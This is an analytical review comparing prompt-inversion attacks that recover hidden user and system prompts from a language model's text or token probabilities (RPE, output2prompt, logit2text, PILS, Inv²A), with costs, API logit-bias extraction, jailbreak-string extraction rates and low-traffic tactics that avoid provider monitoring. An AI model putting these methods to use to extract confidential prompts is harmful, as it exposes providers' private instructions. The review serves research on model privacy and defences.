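Li and Klabjan started with the same approach of guessing the prompt from a single answer, then improved it in stages into a method they call Reverse Prompt Engineering (RPE). They used GPT-3.5 to make the guesses in all their experiments.

Li and Klabjan give the example of a hidden prompt about ideas for start-up companies. From one answer, GPT-3.5 guessed a prompt that mentioned customer service, data analytics and cybersecurity, none of which were in the original. The target model had added these itself, and a single answer doesn't show which details came from the prompt. When Li and Klabjan gave GPT-3.5 five answers and told it that they all came from the same prompt, its new guess left out customer service and data analytics and included three things that the first had missed: the number two, AI, and the companies' missions.

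To use invented numbers, suppose a detail appears in 95% of answers if the prompt asks for it and in 30% if it doesn't. Seeing the detail in one answer multiplies the odds that the prompt asked for it by about 3. Seeing it in the other four answers as well raises that factor to about 318 (0.95⁵/0.3⁵). Seeing it in only one of the five divides the odds by about 12,000.

Comparing answers only works for details that vary between them. If the target model mentions data analytics whenever anyone asks about start-ups, the phrase will be in all five answers, and the guesser must already have learned that the model does this.

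### Rerunning the candidates

In the next stage, GPT-3.5 proposes five candidate prompts instead of one. RPE runs each candidate once and compares the new answer with the five observed answers. The comparison uses ROUGE-1, a score for the single words that two texts share, regardless of order. If candidate i's answer has overlaps sᵢ₁ to sᵢ₅ with the observed answers, the candidate's score is

$$s_i = \frac{\operatorname{mean}(s_{i1},\dots,s_{i5}) + \max(s_{i1},\dots,s_{i5})}{2}$$

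Li and Klabjan included the maximum because a good prompt can produce an answer close to one of the five but unlike the rest. With five answers, the formula gives the best match a weight of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. A candidate prompt scores 0.5 if its answer has an overlap of 0.5 with each of the five. It scores 0.62 if one overlap is 0.8 and the other four are 0.35, although the mean overlap is then only 0.44.

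RPE reruns each candidate because an outsider can't compute the likelihood. If a candidate is right, its answers should look like the observed ones. But RPE runs each candidate only once, so an unlucky answer can give a good prompt a low score. Word overlap is also a crude measure. A candidate that lists customer service and data analytics will produce an answer containing those words, which then overlaps more with any observed answer that mentions them. The maximum therefore rewards some of the copying that the five answers were meant to prevent, while the mean penalizes it. In Li and Klabjan's tests, the combined score worked better than the mean or the maximum alone.

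The full method then revises the candidates in five rounds. In each round, GPT-3.5 describes how a candidate's answer differs from the observed answers, summarises the differences, and rewrites the candidate to reduce them. RPE runs and scores the rewritten candidates, then replaces the weakest old candidates with the better new ones. After the last round, it returns the highest-scoring candidate. Li and Klabjan took the idea from genetic algorithms, which improve a population of solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting them. Genetic algorithms usually also combine pairs of solutions, but RPE revises each candidate separately.

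### RPE against output2prompt

Li and Klabjan built three test sets of 100 prompts each. The mixed set has 20 prompts from each of five collections: role-play instructions, maths problems, questions that invite common misconceptions, simple instructions and creative-writing tasks. The hard set contains only role-play instructions, and the easy set contains only simple instructions.

RPE used no training prompts, but its average cosine similarity over the three sets was 6.2% higher than output2prompt's on outputs from the chat version of Llama-2 7B and 10.9% higher on outputs from GPT-3.5.

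RPE had some advantages in this comparison, though. Output2prompt had been trained only on Llama-2 outputs, while RPE used GPT-3.5 to guess prompts given to GPT-3.5. That may explain why the gain was larger on GPT-3.5's outputs. In one printed example, output2prompt received the same five outputs as RPE. If it received only five throughout, it had far fewer than the 64 it was trained on. Li and Klabjan also report only cosine similarity, which is a poor measure of whether either method recovered a prompt's wording.

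RPE did best on the mixed set, less well on the easy set and worst on the hard set. It did better on the mixed set than on the easy one because the mixed set includes maths problems. A model solving a maths problem tends to repeat the question, but it answers a simple instruction with extra material that obscures the prompt. On the hard set, RPE's score was 4.8% lower than on the mixed set with OpenAI's older embedding model, and 11.9% lower with the newer one. Li and Klabjan attribute this drop to restrictions in the prompts, such as "do not write explanations".

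They also used the hard set to compare RPE with the version of output2prompt trained on system prompts. That version normally uses 64 items that the chatbot produces when asked about itself, while RPE used five ordinary answers.

| Input to output2prompt | RPE's advantage, older embedding model | RPE's advantage, newer embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 items | 2.3% | 8.1% |
| The five answers that RPE read | not given | 11.7% |
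| Five of the 64 items, picked at random | not given | 20.4% |

Output2prompt did better with RPE's five answers than with five items of the kind it was trained on. This may be because an ordinary answer contains more text than a one-sentence self-description.

RPE's 2.3% lead over output2prompt on the full 64 items is small. With the older embedding model, RPE scores about 85 or 86 on the hard set, and output2prompt about 83 or 84. Zhang and colleagues reported 83.9 for their inverter on the same collection of role-play prompts, and 92.0 after they fine-tuned it on 50 examples. If they used the same embedding model, a fine-tuned output2prompt would probably have beaten RPE here, though an attacker would need those 50 examples and RPE needs none.

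One system prompt in the hard set tells the model to act as an artist and use keyboard characters to draw whatever object the user names, writing nothing else. All five answers were the same drawing of a cat, so they contained almost no information about the prompt. RPE returned a request to generate that drawing, followed by the drawing itself. Output2prompt returned strings of symbols, partly because T5's vocabulary lacks some of the characters. Li and Klabjan count this as a success for RPE because its guess is readable and coherent. But the guess describes a single user request and misses the system prompt's instruction to draw any object.

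### What RPE costs

RPE makes 230 calls to a language model for each hidden prompt, using about 100,000 input tokens and 30,000 output tokens. Output2prompt needs 1.92 million calls to build its training set, then 64 more for each prompt it recovers. RPE uses fewer calls in total until the attacker has recovered more than 11,000 prompts.

The attacker also needs only five answers from the target, because the other calls go to a model under the attacker's own account. A provider watching for suspicious traffic would see the same question five times.

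Those calls work best if the attacker can use the same model as the target. Li and Klabjan name GPT-3.5 as the model behind RPE in every experiment, so they seem to have rerun the candidates on GPT-3.5 even when the observed answers came from Llama-2. If so, even the correct prompt would score lower, because GPT-3.5 would answer it in a different style from Llama-2.

### Useful guesses without a true prompt

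Li and Klabjan suggest that people could use RPE to imitate good writing. They ran it on a marketing plan, the design of the video game *Don't Starve*, and the lyrics of songs by Taylor Swift and Metallica. They then changed the subject in each recovered prompt, had GPT-3.5 write new text from it, and compared the result with text from a standard template. College students preferred the RPE version in 19 of 21 votes for marketing plans, 16 of 21 for games and 31 of 42 for lyrics.

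Nobody wrote *Don't Starve* or the songs by prompting a language model, so RPE had no hidden prompt to recover. The votes show that a guessed prompt can be a good starting point for new text, which may be all that some users want, but not that the guesses are accurate.

### The 2026 retest

Suhail and colleagues also ran RPE in their 2026 test on 100 ShareGPT prompts, with Qwen3-0.6B as the target. RPE scored 2.4 on BLEU and 65.3 on cosine similarity. Output2prompt, retrained on this target's outputs, scored 33 to 41 on BLEU and 87 to 89 on cosine similarity.

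This reverses the ranking Li and Klabjan found. Some of the difference comes from output2prompt, which in 2026 had been trained on the right target model and, in two of its three versions, on 400 ShareGPT prompts. But that can't explain why RPE itself did so badly.

The most likely reason is the model doing the guessing. Suhail and colleagues don't name the model they used. They describe RPE in one place as querying the target with its own responses, and in another as repeatedly querying "a powerful LLM". If they used the target, a model with 0.6 billion parameters had to infer the prompt, describe the differences between answers and revise its own guesses. Ye and colleagues tried something similar with a larger model, the chat version of Llama-2 7B. They gave it four worked examples and asked it to guess prompts from its own outputs, and it scored a BLEU of 1.3.

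If Suhail and colleagues did use a powerful model, the low score is harder to explain. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 reached a BLEU of 15.5 from a single output, without reruns or revisions, although on different prompts.

In the retest, RPE's cosine similarity also has an oddly wide margin of 8.6 points, compared with less than one point for output2prompt on the same 100 prompts. An 8.6-point margin is too wide for a standard error over 100 prompts, so either it is a standard deviation or Suhail and colleagues ran RPE on far fewer prompts.

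RPE did much better when Suhail and colleagues ran the guessed prompts through Qwen and compared the new answers with the originals. The cosine similarity between the answers was 88.8, slightly higher than for any version of output2prompt, though the margin of error is again wide. This strength is expected, because RPE selects candidates by the answers they produce. A prompt can share few words with the original and still lead to an answer on the same subject. Suhail and colleagues conclude that prompting a capable model can't replace a trained inverter for exact recovery. Their result supports this for the version of RPE they ran, but it doesn't establish what a capable model could do.

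### GPT-4o with four examples

Ye and colleagues tested plain guessing on a larger scale, with 500 prompts from each of eight collections. They used few-shot prompting, showing GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o four outputs with their prompts and then asking it to guess the prompt for a fifth. Both the guesser and output2prompt received one output per hidden prompt. The target model was the chat version of Llama-2 7B.

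| Guesser | BLEU | Exact match | Cosine similarity | Judge's yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, four examples | 15.5 | 0.8 | 58.3 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o, four examples | 26.8 | 4.3 | 75.3 | 65.4 |
| output2prompt | 35.3 | 4.0 | 77.1 | 59.5 |

Output2prompt, which had trained on 15,000 prompts from each of the same eight collections, scored clearly higher on BLEU. GPT-4o recovered about as many prompts exactly, and the judge accepted more of its guesses. The judge was also GPT-4o, so it may have favoured guesses phrased the way it would phrase them. The setup also favoured output2prompt, because Ye and colleagues had fine-tuned the target model on each collection. This could have given the model's answers patterns that output2prompt could learn from thousands of examples, while GPT-4o had only four.

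On synthetic system prompts, with eight outputs per prompt, output2prompt's lead was wider. It scored a BLEU of 21.3, compared with 11.0 for GPT-4o and 7.8 for GPT-3.5. These prompts share a template, which probably helped output2prompt.

The order changed when the prompts were unfamiliar. Ye and colleagues also gave GPT-4o their transfer test, which used four other target models and added the unfamiliar Anthropic HH prompts to the eight collections. The BLEU scores were:

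| Target model | output2prompt, familiar prompts | GPT-4o, same prompts | output2prompt, unfamiliar prompts | GPT-4o, same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 17.7 | 15.3 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.0 | 20.7 | 8.3 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.6 | 19.4 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Llama-2 13B | 35.0 | 29.5 | 12.4 | 29.6 |

For all four models, Output2prompt did better than GPT-4o on familiar prompts and worse on unfamiliar ones. The largest gap was for Llama-2 13B, 29.6 against 12.4.

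GPT-4o's scores also help estimate how much of output2prompt's fall is due to unfamiliarity, because Anthropic HH might be a harder collection for any guesser. Averaged over the four models, GPT-4o's BLEU fell from 21.2 to 18.1, or about 15%, while output2prompt's fell from 26.8 to 9.1, or about two-thirds. Most of output2prompt's fall therefore seems to come from its training data. However, it is unclear where GPT-4o's four examples came from. If they were from Anthropic HH, GPT-4o had a small sample of the new style that output2prompt lacked.

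This fits the earlier evidence that much of what a trained inverter learns is the prior of its training collection. GPT-4o's prior covers almost anything a person might type, so it is badly wrong less often, but it has to choose between many more wordings of the same request.

An attacker with thousands of prompts like the target's should train an inverter, but one who knows nothing about the hidden prompt would do better to ask a good general model. Combining the two could also work. RPE can rerun candidates from any source, so an attacker could add a trained inverter's guess to the starting set and choose among the candidates by how closely their outputs match the observed answers.

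GPT-4o's advantage on unfamiliar prompts may come partly from memorization. Anthropic HH has been public since 2022, and the other collections are public too, so any of them could have been in GPT-4o's training data. The prompts were new to output2prompt, but only OpenAI knows whether GPT-4o was trained on them. A fair test would need prompts written after the general model's training ended.

The models are also old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4o from May 2024, and both are well behind the general models available in late 2026. With the same four-example method, BLEU on familiar prompts rose from 15.5 with GPT-3.5 to 26.8 with GPT-4o, which is within nine points of a trained inverter's score. A newer model can replace the guesser in either method without retraining, whereas output2prompt still depends on T5. The best general models of 2026 would very likely do better than GPT-4o. How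 much better is uncertain, because many prompts can lead to the same answer, and a stronger guesser can't recover wording that had no effect on the text.

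## Text against probabilities

Prompt wording that never changes the output text can still change the model's output probabilities. In 2023 this gave probability-based inversion a clear lead, with logit2text recovering nearly a quarter of the chat model's prompts exactly and the text inverter recovering none. Text-based inversion has since taken the lead and probability-based inversion has regained it, but the later experiments also changed the amount of output and training data each inverter received.

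### Sixty-four outputs against one position

Zhang and colleagues compared output2prompt with logit2text in 2024, using prompts from Instructions-2M and both versions of Llama-2 7B.

| Target | Inverter | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | logit2text | 93.5 | 53.4 | 75.7 | 26.6 |
| Chat | output2prompt | 96.7 | 56.8 | 79.5 | 21.1 |
| Base | logit2text | 94.0 | 55.6 | 77.3 | 28.5 |
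| Base | output2prompt | 96.7 | 67.7 | 83.8 | 41.0 |

On the base model, output2prompt scored higher on all four metrics. On the chat model, it scored higher on three but 5.5 points lower on exact match, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. It got more words right on average but recovered fewer prompts without a mistake. This can happen because a guess with one wrong word in twenty scores about 95 on token F1 but zero on exact match. The version of output2prompt that encodes all its outputs jointly recovered 25.0% of prompts exactly, which closes most of the gap.

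The size of the win on the chat model depends on which logit2text scores are used. Morris and colleagues reported a BLEU of 58.3 and an exact-match rate of 23.4%. Nazir and colleagues list those scores beside a lower pair, 51.7 and 17.0%, and attribute the higher pair to a variant optimised for Llama-2 Chat. Zhang and colleagues probably reran logit2text, because their figures match neither pair and their error bars imply about 1,000 test prompts instead of 250.

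output2prompt scores 1.5 points lower on BLEU and 2.3 points lower on exact match than the results Morris and colleagues reported, but both differences are within the sampling error. It scores higher on token F1 and cosine similarity, and does better on the base model, whichever set of scores is used for the comparison.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how many outputs output2prompt, which uses only text, needed to beat logit2text, which uses probabilities, on the chat model. It needed two outputs to do better on cosine similarity and 32 to do better on BLEU. A couple of outputs usually reveal a prompt's subject, but recovering its wording takes more. The BLEU result does not hold against the 58.3 that Morris and colleagues reported for logit2text, because output2prompt reached only 57.7 even with 256 outputs.

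All of this is consistent with the 2023 experiment, in which the text inverter seems to have received a single output. In 2024, output2prompt received 64 outputs of up to 64 tokens each, or up to 4,096 tokens in total, while logit2text still received the probabilities at one position. A chat model often produces only a generic word like "Sure" at that position. The probabilities there contain traces of the whole prompt, but the inverter must learn to interpret them, whereas a longer answer often repeats words from the prompt.

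Zhang and colleagues add that a model pretrained on text is easier to adapt to text than to probabilities. The amount of training each model needed fits that explanation. Output2prompt trained on 30,000 prompts for three epochs, while logit2text trained on about two million prompts for a hundred epochs. Counting repeats, logit2text used more than 2,000 times as many training examples, although each of output2prompt's examples contained 64 outputs.

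### Probabilities at every step of the answer

In June 2025, Nazir and colleagues released PILS ("prompt inversion from logprob sequences"), an inverter that uses token probabilities from the whole answer instead of only its start. The target model answers the hidden prompt once, always choosing the most likely token, and PILS collects the probabilities at each step. A T5 model then turns this sequence of probabilities into a guess at the prompt.

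Sixteen full vectors for Llama-2 would contain 512,000 numbers, but most of them are redundant. The model's last layer produces a hidden state h, a list of D numbers, and the score of each token i is the product of h with that token's fixed weights, wᵢ. For Llama-2 7B, D is 4,096. Turning scores into log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from every token's score, so the constant disappears when one compares a token with a reference token r:

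$$\log p_i - \log p_r = (w_i - w_r)\cdot h$$

Each token therefore gives one linear equation in D unknowns. If D were 2, the differences for two suitable tokens would determine both numbers in h, and the weights would then give the differences for the other 31,997 tokens. In the real model D is 4,096, so 4,096 suitable differences contain all the information in the 32,000 probabilities. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, because the differences are the hidden state in another coordinate system, which the inverter can learn to use. Some tokens have nearly dependent weights, so Nazir and colleagues used 100 more tokens than the minimum and picked them at random.

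One-step PILS, a version trained on a single position, provides a test of the compression because it has the same information as logit2text. On the base model, the two had almost the same BLEU scores, 59.3 and 59.2. On the chat model, one-step PILS scored 55.3, while the two logit2text variants scored 51.7 and 58.3.

The algebra also implies that about 4,100 entries of the probability vector are enough if they always belong to the same suitable tokens. Morris and colleagues' inverter needed almost the whole vector, probably because it had trained on complete vectors and couldn't cope with gaps, rather than because the information was spread across the entire vocabulary. When they retrained a small inverter on the most likely tokens, the set of tokens changed from prompt to prompt, so the inverter never had a fixed set of equations to learn.

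Compression also reduces the number of values an attacker must extract through an API. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate about 4,600 values per position, compared with 100,277 for logit2text, so PILS could read 21 positions and still need fewer values. The saving is smaller for Llama-2 because its vocabulary is smaller. PILS needs fewer values than logit2text for up to seven positions, but its best results use 64, which takes about 270,000 values.

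An attacker who collects these values with logit bias also needs a way to hold the earlier text fixed when measuring later positions. The bias normally applies at every step, so raising one token's score can change the start of the answer before the attacker reaches the position of interest. Nazir and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can block the attack by removing logit bias, which would not stop output2prompt.

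### How much PILS gained

Nazir and colleagues tested the inverters on Instructions-2M and on two unfamiliar collections, a set of coding prompts and Anthropic HH. These are the results for Llama-2 7B Chat, with the better variant of logit2text:

| Inverter | Instructions-2M, BLEU | Instructions-2M, exact | Code, BLEU | Code, exact | Anthropic HH, BLEU | Anthropic HH, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
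| logit2text | 58.3 | 23.4 | 44.4 | 8.2 | 25.6 | 6.6 |
| output2prompt | 56.8 | 21.1 | 61.2 | 16.9 | 17.9 | 1.2 |
| PILS, 16 steps | 71.8 | 40.5 | 65.1 | 23.4 | 29.1 | 6.6 |
| PILS, trained on 16 steps, tested on 32 | 75.8 | 45.4 | 83.0 | 56.7 | 34.4 | 9.9 |
| PILS, trained on 32 steps, tested on 64 | 79.4 | 51.1 | 85.0 | 60.5 | 39.3 | 13.0 |

With 64 steps, PILS recovered 60.5% of the coding prompts exactly. The best earlier method on those prompts used only text and recovered 16.9%. This difference is the largest gain in the table.

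Of the two older inverters, output2prompt beat logit2text by 17 BLEU points on code and lost by 8 on Anthropic HH, both unfamiliar collections. Answers to coding prompts tend to restate the task, which helps a text inverter. Anthropic HH contains many harmful requests, which the chat model refuses. For example, when a prompt asked for the best way to kill a human being, the model gave a standard refusal that mentioned harming or killing. Sixty-four refusals would be much alike, while the probabilities behind them might still differ from one harmful prompt to another. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has scored the refused prompts separately.

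Output2prompt's BLEU of 61.2 on code is also higher than its score on the familiar prompts. An inverter trained on Instructions-2M can evidently handle some new collections, so its reported BLEU of 2.5 on ShareGPT looks even more suspicious.

Nazir and colleagues' comparison with DORY, the method based on a model's uncertainty, is less informative because the training data for PILS included both of the collections used in the comparison. PILS had a BLEU of about 80 on the two collections, while DORY's reported scores were 22.6 and 11.2.

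### Why later steps help

The largest jump in the table comes from giving the same inverter more of the answer. On coding prompts, going from 16 steps to 32 raised exact recovery from 23.4% to 56.7%. (The paper's abstract puts the gain from extra steps at 5 to 27 points, but its tables show changes in exact match from 0.2 to 33 points, depending on the target and the prompts.)

One of the printed examples suggests why code benefits so much. The hidden prompt was a request for a Python script to find the average of numbers stored in an array. The chat model's answer began with "Sure!" and introduced a simple Python script, repeating the request's words from "the average" to "an array". If each word and the exclamation mark count as one token, the first 16 tokens stop just before "an array". An inverter given 32 tokens recovers the whole request almost word for word.

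Nazir and colleagues also tracked how the probability an inverter gave each word of a prompt changed as the inverter received more steps. Much of a prompt was recoverable after a few steps, but in one example "felt" and "afraid" took longer. "Afraid" became recoverable once the answer contained "fear". "Felt" became recoverable after "have", which is harder to explain and may reflect evidence in the probabilities that a reader of the text would miss.

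PILS receives the text of the answer as well as the probabilities, because the most likely token in each vector is the token the target model outputs. It is therefore unclear how much PILS gains from the probabilities and how much from having the answer at all. Training a text inverter on the same two million answers, cut at the same length, and comparing it with PILS would separate the two effects cleanly, but Nazir and colleagues report no such test.

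The nearest substitute is the sample inverter from 2023, which scored a BLEU of 25.6 and recovered no prompts exactly on the chat model. With 16 steps, PILS scored a BLEU of 71.8 and recovered 40.5% of prompts exactly. If the 2023 inverter was given a reasonably long output, most of that difference must come from the probabilities, but Morris and colleagues don't report its length.

Probabilities add less on the base model, because it often repeats its prompt verbatim. Output2prompt recovered 41.0% of the base model's prompts exactly, compared with 44.7% for PILS at 16 steps and 51.2% at 32. On the chat model, which paraphrases, PILS had almost double output2prompt's rate even at 16 steps.

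The best jailbreak string beat PILS on the base model for both unfamiliar collections. It extracted 61.5% of the coding prompts and 64.5% of the Anthropic HH prompts, compared with 48.1% and 35.4% for PILS at 32 steps. But the average jailbreak string extracted only 13 to 14%.

### System messages, a newer target and a change of target

PILS did much worse on system prompts. Nazir and colleagues gave Llama-2 Chat real system prompts, asked it "Who are you?" and gave the inverter 64 steps of the answer. On the role-play prompts, PILS had a BLEU of 7.7 and a token F1 of 38.3, compared with 2.7 and 25.3 for output2prompt. On the 29 test prompts from the GPT Store, PILS scored 10.8 and 34.1, and output2prompt scored 6.3 and 32.2. The difference in token F1 on the Store prompts is within sampling error.

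Nazir and colleagues blame safety training that discourages models from revealing system messages. The length of the prompts is probably another reason. PILS was trained on prompts of at most about 64 tokens, and one short answer to "Who are you?" can't restate a page of instructions. Output2prompt's usual four requests produce 64 sentences, so PILS won with far less text, though it also had the probabilities. Neither inverter came close to recovering the prompts' wording.

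After fine-tuning on 50 examples, PILS reached a token F1 of 50.7 on the role-play prompts and 43.7 on the Store prompts. Nazir and colleagues compare these scores with 47.9 and 36.3 for a fine-tuned output2prompt. But the two inverters targeted different models (Llama-2 Chat for PILS, GPT-3.5 for output2prompt), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using probabilities.

PILS also did worse on a newer target, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Trained on 16 steps and tested on 32, it recovered 32.6% of the familiar prompts exactly, compared with 45.4% for Llama-2 Chat. On code, the rate fell from 56.7% to 21.6%. Nazir and colleagues suspect that the newer model's more thorough safety and instruction training makes it harder to invert. However, they trained this inverter for 50 passes instead of 100, which may explain part of the drop. They didn't run output2prompt on Llama 3, so it's unclear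 whether recovery from text would drop as much.

When the target model changes and the inverter doesn't, text has a clear advantage. A list of probabilities depends on the target's vocabulary, so an inverter trained on Llama-2 can't read Mistral's probabilities directly. Nazir and colleagues worked around this with the 24,184 tokens that the two vocabularies share. They looked for a Llama-2 hidden state that would give those tokens roughly the probabilities that Mistral gave them, and passed the result to PILS. The token F1 scores on Mistral 7B Instruct were:

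| Prompts | PILS, 16 steps | output2prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions-2M | 37.7 | 61.0 |
| Code | 43.1 | 69.9 |
| Anthropic HH | 19.1 | 35.9 |

PILS didn't transfer well within the Llama-2 family either, even though those models share a vocabulary. Its token F1 on familiar prompts fell from 84.2 on the 7-billion-parameter chat model to 47.4 on the 13-billion-parameter one. Nazir and colleagues suggest that PILS learns quirks of one model's probabilities, while a text inverter must rely on features that most models share. An attacker who can't train on the target model would therefore do better with text, even if the API returned probabilities.

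### Equal training data

Ye and colleagues also tested logit2text on Llama-2 7B Chat, with the same number of training prompts as output2prompt. On user prompts, logit2text had a BLEU of 21.5 and recovered 0.05% of the prompts exactly, while output2prompt had a BLEU of 35.3 from a single output. On synthetic system prompts, logit2text had a BLEU of 9.6, compared with 21.3 for output2prompt.

Logit2text scored lower than output2prompt even though it trained for 25 passes and output2prompt for one. It had reached 58.3 on a different test when trained on about two million prompts, so its score most likely fell because it had too little data. T5 is pretrained on text, but it has to learn to map probabilities to prompts from scratch. The fine-tuned target model may also have helped one method more than the other. Ye and colleagues didn't test PILS.

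In all four of the main comparisons, both inverters were T5 models of the same size, and they worked on the same target model and the same kinds of prompts. Much of the rest differed:

| | Morris and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Nazir and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: outputs per hidden user prompt | apparently 1 | 64 | 64 on Instructions-2M | 1 |
| Text: longest output, in tokens | not reported | 64 for chat, 32 for base | 64 for chat, 32 for base | 256 |
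| Probabilities: positions | 1 | 1 | 1 to 64 | 1 |
| Text: training prompts | not reported | 30,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 per collection |
| Probabilities: training prompts | about 2.3 million | about 2 million | about 2 million | 15,000 per collection |
| Training passes, text / probabilities | not reported / 100 | 3 / 100 | 3 / 100 | 1 / 25 |
| Text: queries per hidden prompt | apparently 1 | 64 | 64 on Instructions-2M | 1 |
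| Probabilities: values to extract | 32,000 | 32,000 | about 4,200 per position | 32,000 |
| Access, text / probabilities | sampled text / all probabilities | sampled text / all probabilities | sampled text / probabilities of chosen tokens | sampled text / all probabilities |

The researchers ran these open models themselves, so they could read the probabilities directly. An outsider would have to extract each value through an API, usually with at least one call per value, so the number of values is a better guide to an attacker's costs than the single run a probability-based inverter needs on a local model.

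Training output2prompt on two million prompts and PILS on 30,000 would settle much of the disagreement. At present, PILS has the best reported results, achieved with the most training data and the most access to the target model, while output2prompt does better when training data is scarce or the target model is new.

### What unlimited samples would reveal

Suppose an attacker could run the hidden prompt as often as they liked, at known sampling settings that exclude no tokens. The share of outputs beginning with each token would approach that token's probability, and so would the share continuing with each token among outputs with the same opening. With enough runs, the attacker could estimate every vector that PILS reads as closely as they liked, so working from text instead of probabilities would only increase the number of runs needed.

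For a token with a one-in-a-million probability, measuring that probability to within 10% from sampled text takes about 100 million runs, or nearly four months at ten runs a second. It takes a single call if the API returns log-probabilities and accepts logit bias. Many of the tokens that PILS needs are even rarer, since it selects tokens at random from the vocabulary.

Later positions require more runs because only runs with the same opening count. If the target model picks its likeliest token 80% of the time, about 3.5% of runs still match PILS's text after 15 tokens (0.8¹⁵). Measuring a one-in-a-million token at the sixteenth position would then take about 2.8 billion runs, or nine years at the same speed. An attacker who can supply the opening avoids the additional runs but still needs the first 100 million.

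There is no reason to reconstruct the probabilities this way if the prompt can be recovered directly from the text, as output2prompt does from 64 outputs. The rare tokens matter only for distinguishing prompts that the common tokens can't.

*3-1* and *1+1* may be a pair of this kind. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts lead to different hidden states, and describes an exact method for recovering prompts from those states. It classes the inverters of Morris et al. and Nazir et al. as approximate. Since log-probability differences determine the hidden state, two sums with the same answer should have slightly different probabilities. The evidence per output, D, would then be tiny rather than zero.

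For example, suppose the two prompts differ only in the probability they give one token, which is two in a million under the true prompt and one in a million under its rival. D is then about 0.0000004 nats. Overcoming prior odds of a million to one against the true prompt would take about 36 million outputs, whereas one sufficiently precise set of probabilities would show the difference.

Sampling cutoffs can make that evidence impossible to recover. If the software keeps only the 50 most likely tokens, even unlimited samples reveal at most 49 differences at each position, far short of the 4,096 that determine Llama-2's hidden state. The attacker can still collect evidence from many different openings. At temperature 0, every run gives the same text, so the attacker has only one response to work with.

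## Recovering a prompt from a single response

Someone who finds a chatbot's answer on a web page usually has only that text and can't run the prompt again. Zhang and colleagues designed output2prompt for 64 outputs, and it does worse with fewer. Two later inverters work from one response. Inv²A, which Ye and colleagues released in November 2025, has the target model itself guess the prompt. PTP, introduced by Suhail and colleagues in July 2026, reads the response backwards and continues in that direction until it has produced a prompt. Text is the only output either method needs, but Inv²A also needs the target model's weights.

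### Inv²A lets the target model write the guess

Output2prompt's decoder has to learn how people phrase prompts from its training set. A target model such as Llama-2 was trained on far more text and already writes fluently, so it could make a better decoder. The simplest way to use it is to give it the output and have it generate a prompt. When Ye and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, the guesses had a BLEU of only 4.75.

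Inv²A therefore puts a trained encoder in front of the target. The encoder half of T5 reads the output and produces vectors of 768 numbers each. A projection layer converts these to vectors of 4,096 numbers, the size Llama-2 7B uses for its tokens. Llama-2 receives them as though they were words, along with the text of the output, and generates the prompt. Training changes only the encoder and the projection, not Llama-2. Together, those two parts have 113 million parameters, about half as many as output2prompt.

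The attacker needs the target's weights because no chat interface lets a user insert vectors in place of words, and because training the encoder requires tracing errors back through every layer of the target.

The first training stage is contrastive. It pulls together the encodings of outputs that came from the same prompt and pushes apart those from different prompts. For an output y, let P be a set of other outputs from the same prompt, and let U contain P and some outputs from other prompts. The loss is

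$$L = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{y^+\in P}\ln\frac{e^{s(y,\,y^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{y'\in U}e^{s(y,\,y')/\tau}}$$

Here s is the similarity of two encodings, and τ is a constant unrelated to the sampling temperature. Ye and colleagues used four outputs from the same prompt and sixteen from other prompts. Suppose τ is 1, and y has a similarity of 2 with each of the four and 0 with each of the sixteen. The fraction is then 16% for each of the four. If their similarity with y increases from 2 to 4, the fraction rises to 23%, close to the maximum of 25%.

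This stage trains the encoder to ignore random differences in wording between runs, but may also train it to ignore useful clues. If only one answer in ten shows that the prompt contained options, the encoder gets a lower loss by leaving that detail out.

The second stage is ordinary supervised training on outputs paired with their true prompts. It adjusts the vectors so that the frozen target assigns a higher probability to the true prompt. Because the projection starts from random values, the first fifth of the data is used to train it alone. The rest is used to train the projection and the encoder together.

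An optional search can improve a doubtful guess. The target model rewrites the observed output three times in other words, and Inv²A guesses a prompt from each version. The search then keeps the guess under which the target would have been most likely to produce the original output:

$$\tilde y^{*} = \arg\max_{\tilde y}\; p\big(y \mid \mathrm{guess}(\tilde y)\big)$$

This is the likelihood from Bayes' rule. Li and Klabjan's method had to approximate it by rerunning each candidate, but an attacker with the weights can compute it directly. The search runs only when the probability under the first guess is below 0.5, which happened for about 15% of outputs. (The probability of a long answer as a whole is almost never as high as 0.5, so this threshold probably applies to an average per token.)

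### Results on eight collections

Ye and colleagues ran Inv²A on the same eight collections of user prompts as output2prompt and GPT-4o, again with one output per prompt. Its average cosine similarity was 82.1, compared with 77.1 for output2prompt, and it also had higher BLEU and exact-match scores. Most of its advantage on exact match comes from one collection, ArXiv Math:

| Test prompts | BLEU, Inv²A | BLEU, output2prompt | Exact match, Inv²A | Exact match, output2prompt |
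|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight collections | 41.8 | 35.3 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| ArXiv Math only | 84.9 | 82.6 | 44.1 | 0.0 |
| The other seven | 35.6 | 28.6 | 5.6 | 4.6 |

Many ArXiv Math prompts seem to share a fixed opening about an AI assistant with expertise in maths, which would explain why every trained inverter has a high BLEU there. Yet output2prompt recovered none of them exactly, despite a token F1 of 93, and neither did Logit2text. Both write their guesses with T5, whose vocabulary lacks some characters, so a single such character in the shared opening would rule out an exact match. GPT-4o, which doesn't have this limitation, recovered 16% of the same prompts from four examples.

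Without ArXiv Math, Inv²A's lead on exact match shrinks from 6.4 points to about one, while its lead on BLEU grows slightly, to seven. (The 4.77-point average BLEU gain in the paper's abstract is the mean of the gains on user prompts and on system prompts, where the lead was smaller.)

Inv²A had another advantage because its decoder was the target model, which Ye and colleagues had fine-tuned on 50,000 examples from each collection. The ArXiv Math collection has only about 50,000 examples, so the decoder had already been trained on nearly all the test prompts unless the researchers set them aside beforehand, which they don't mention. That could explain part of the 44%.

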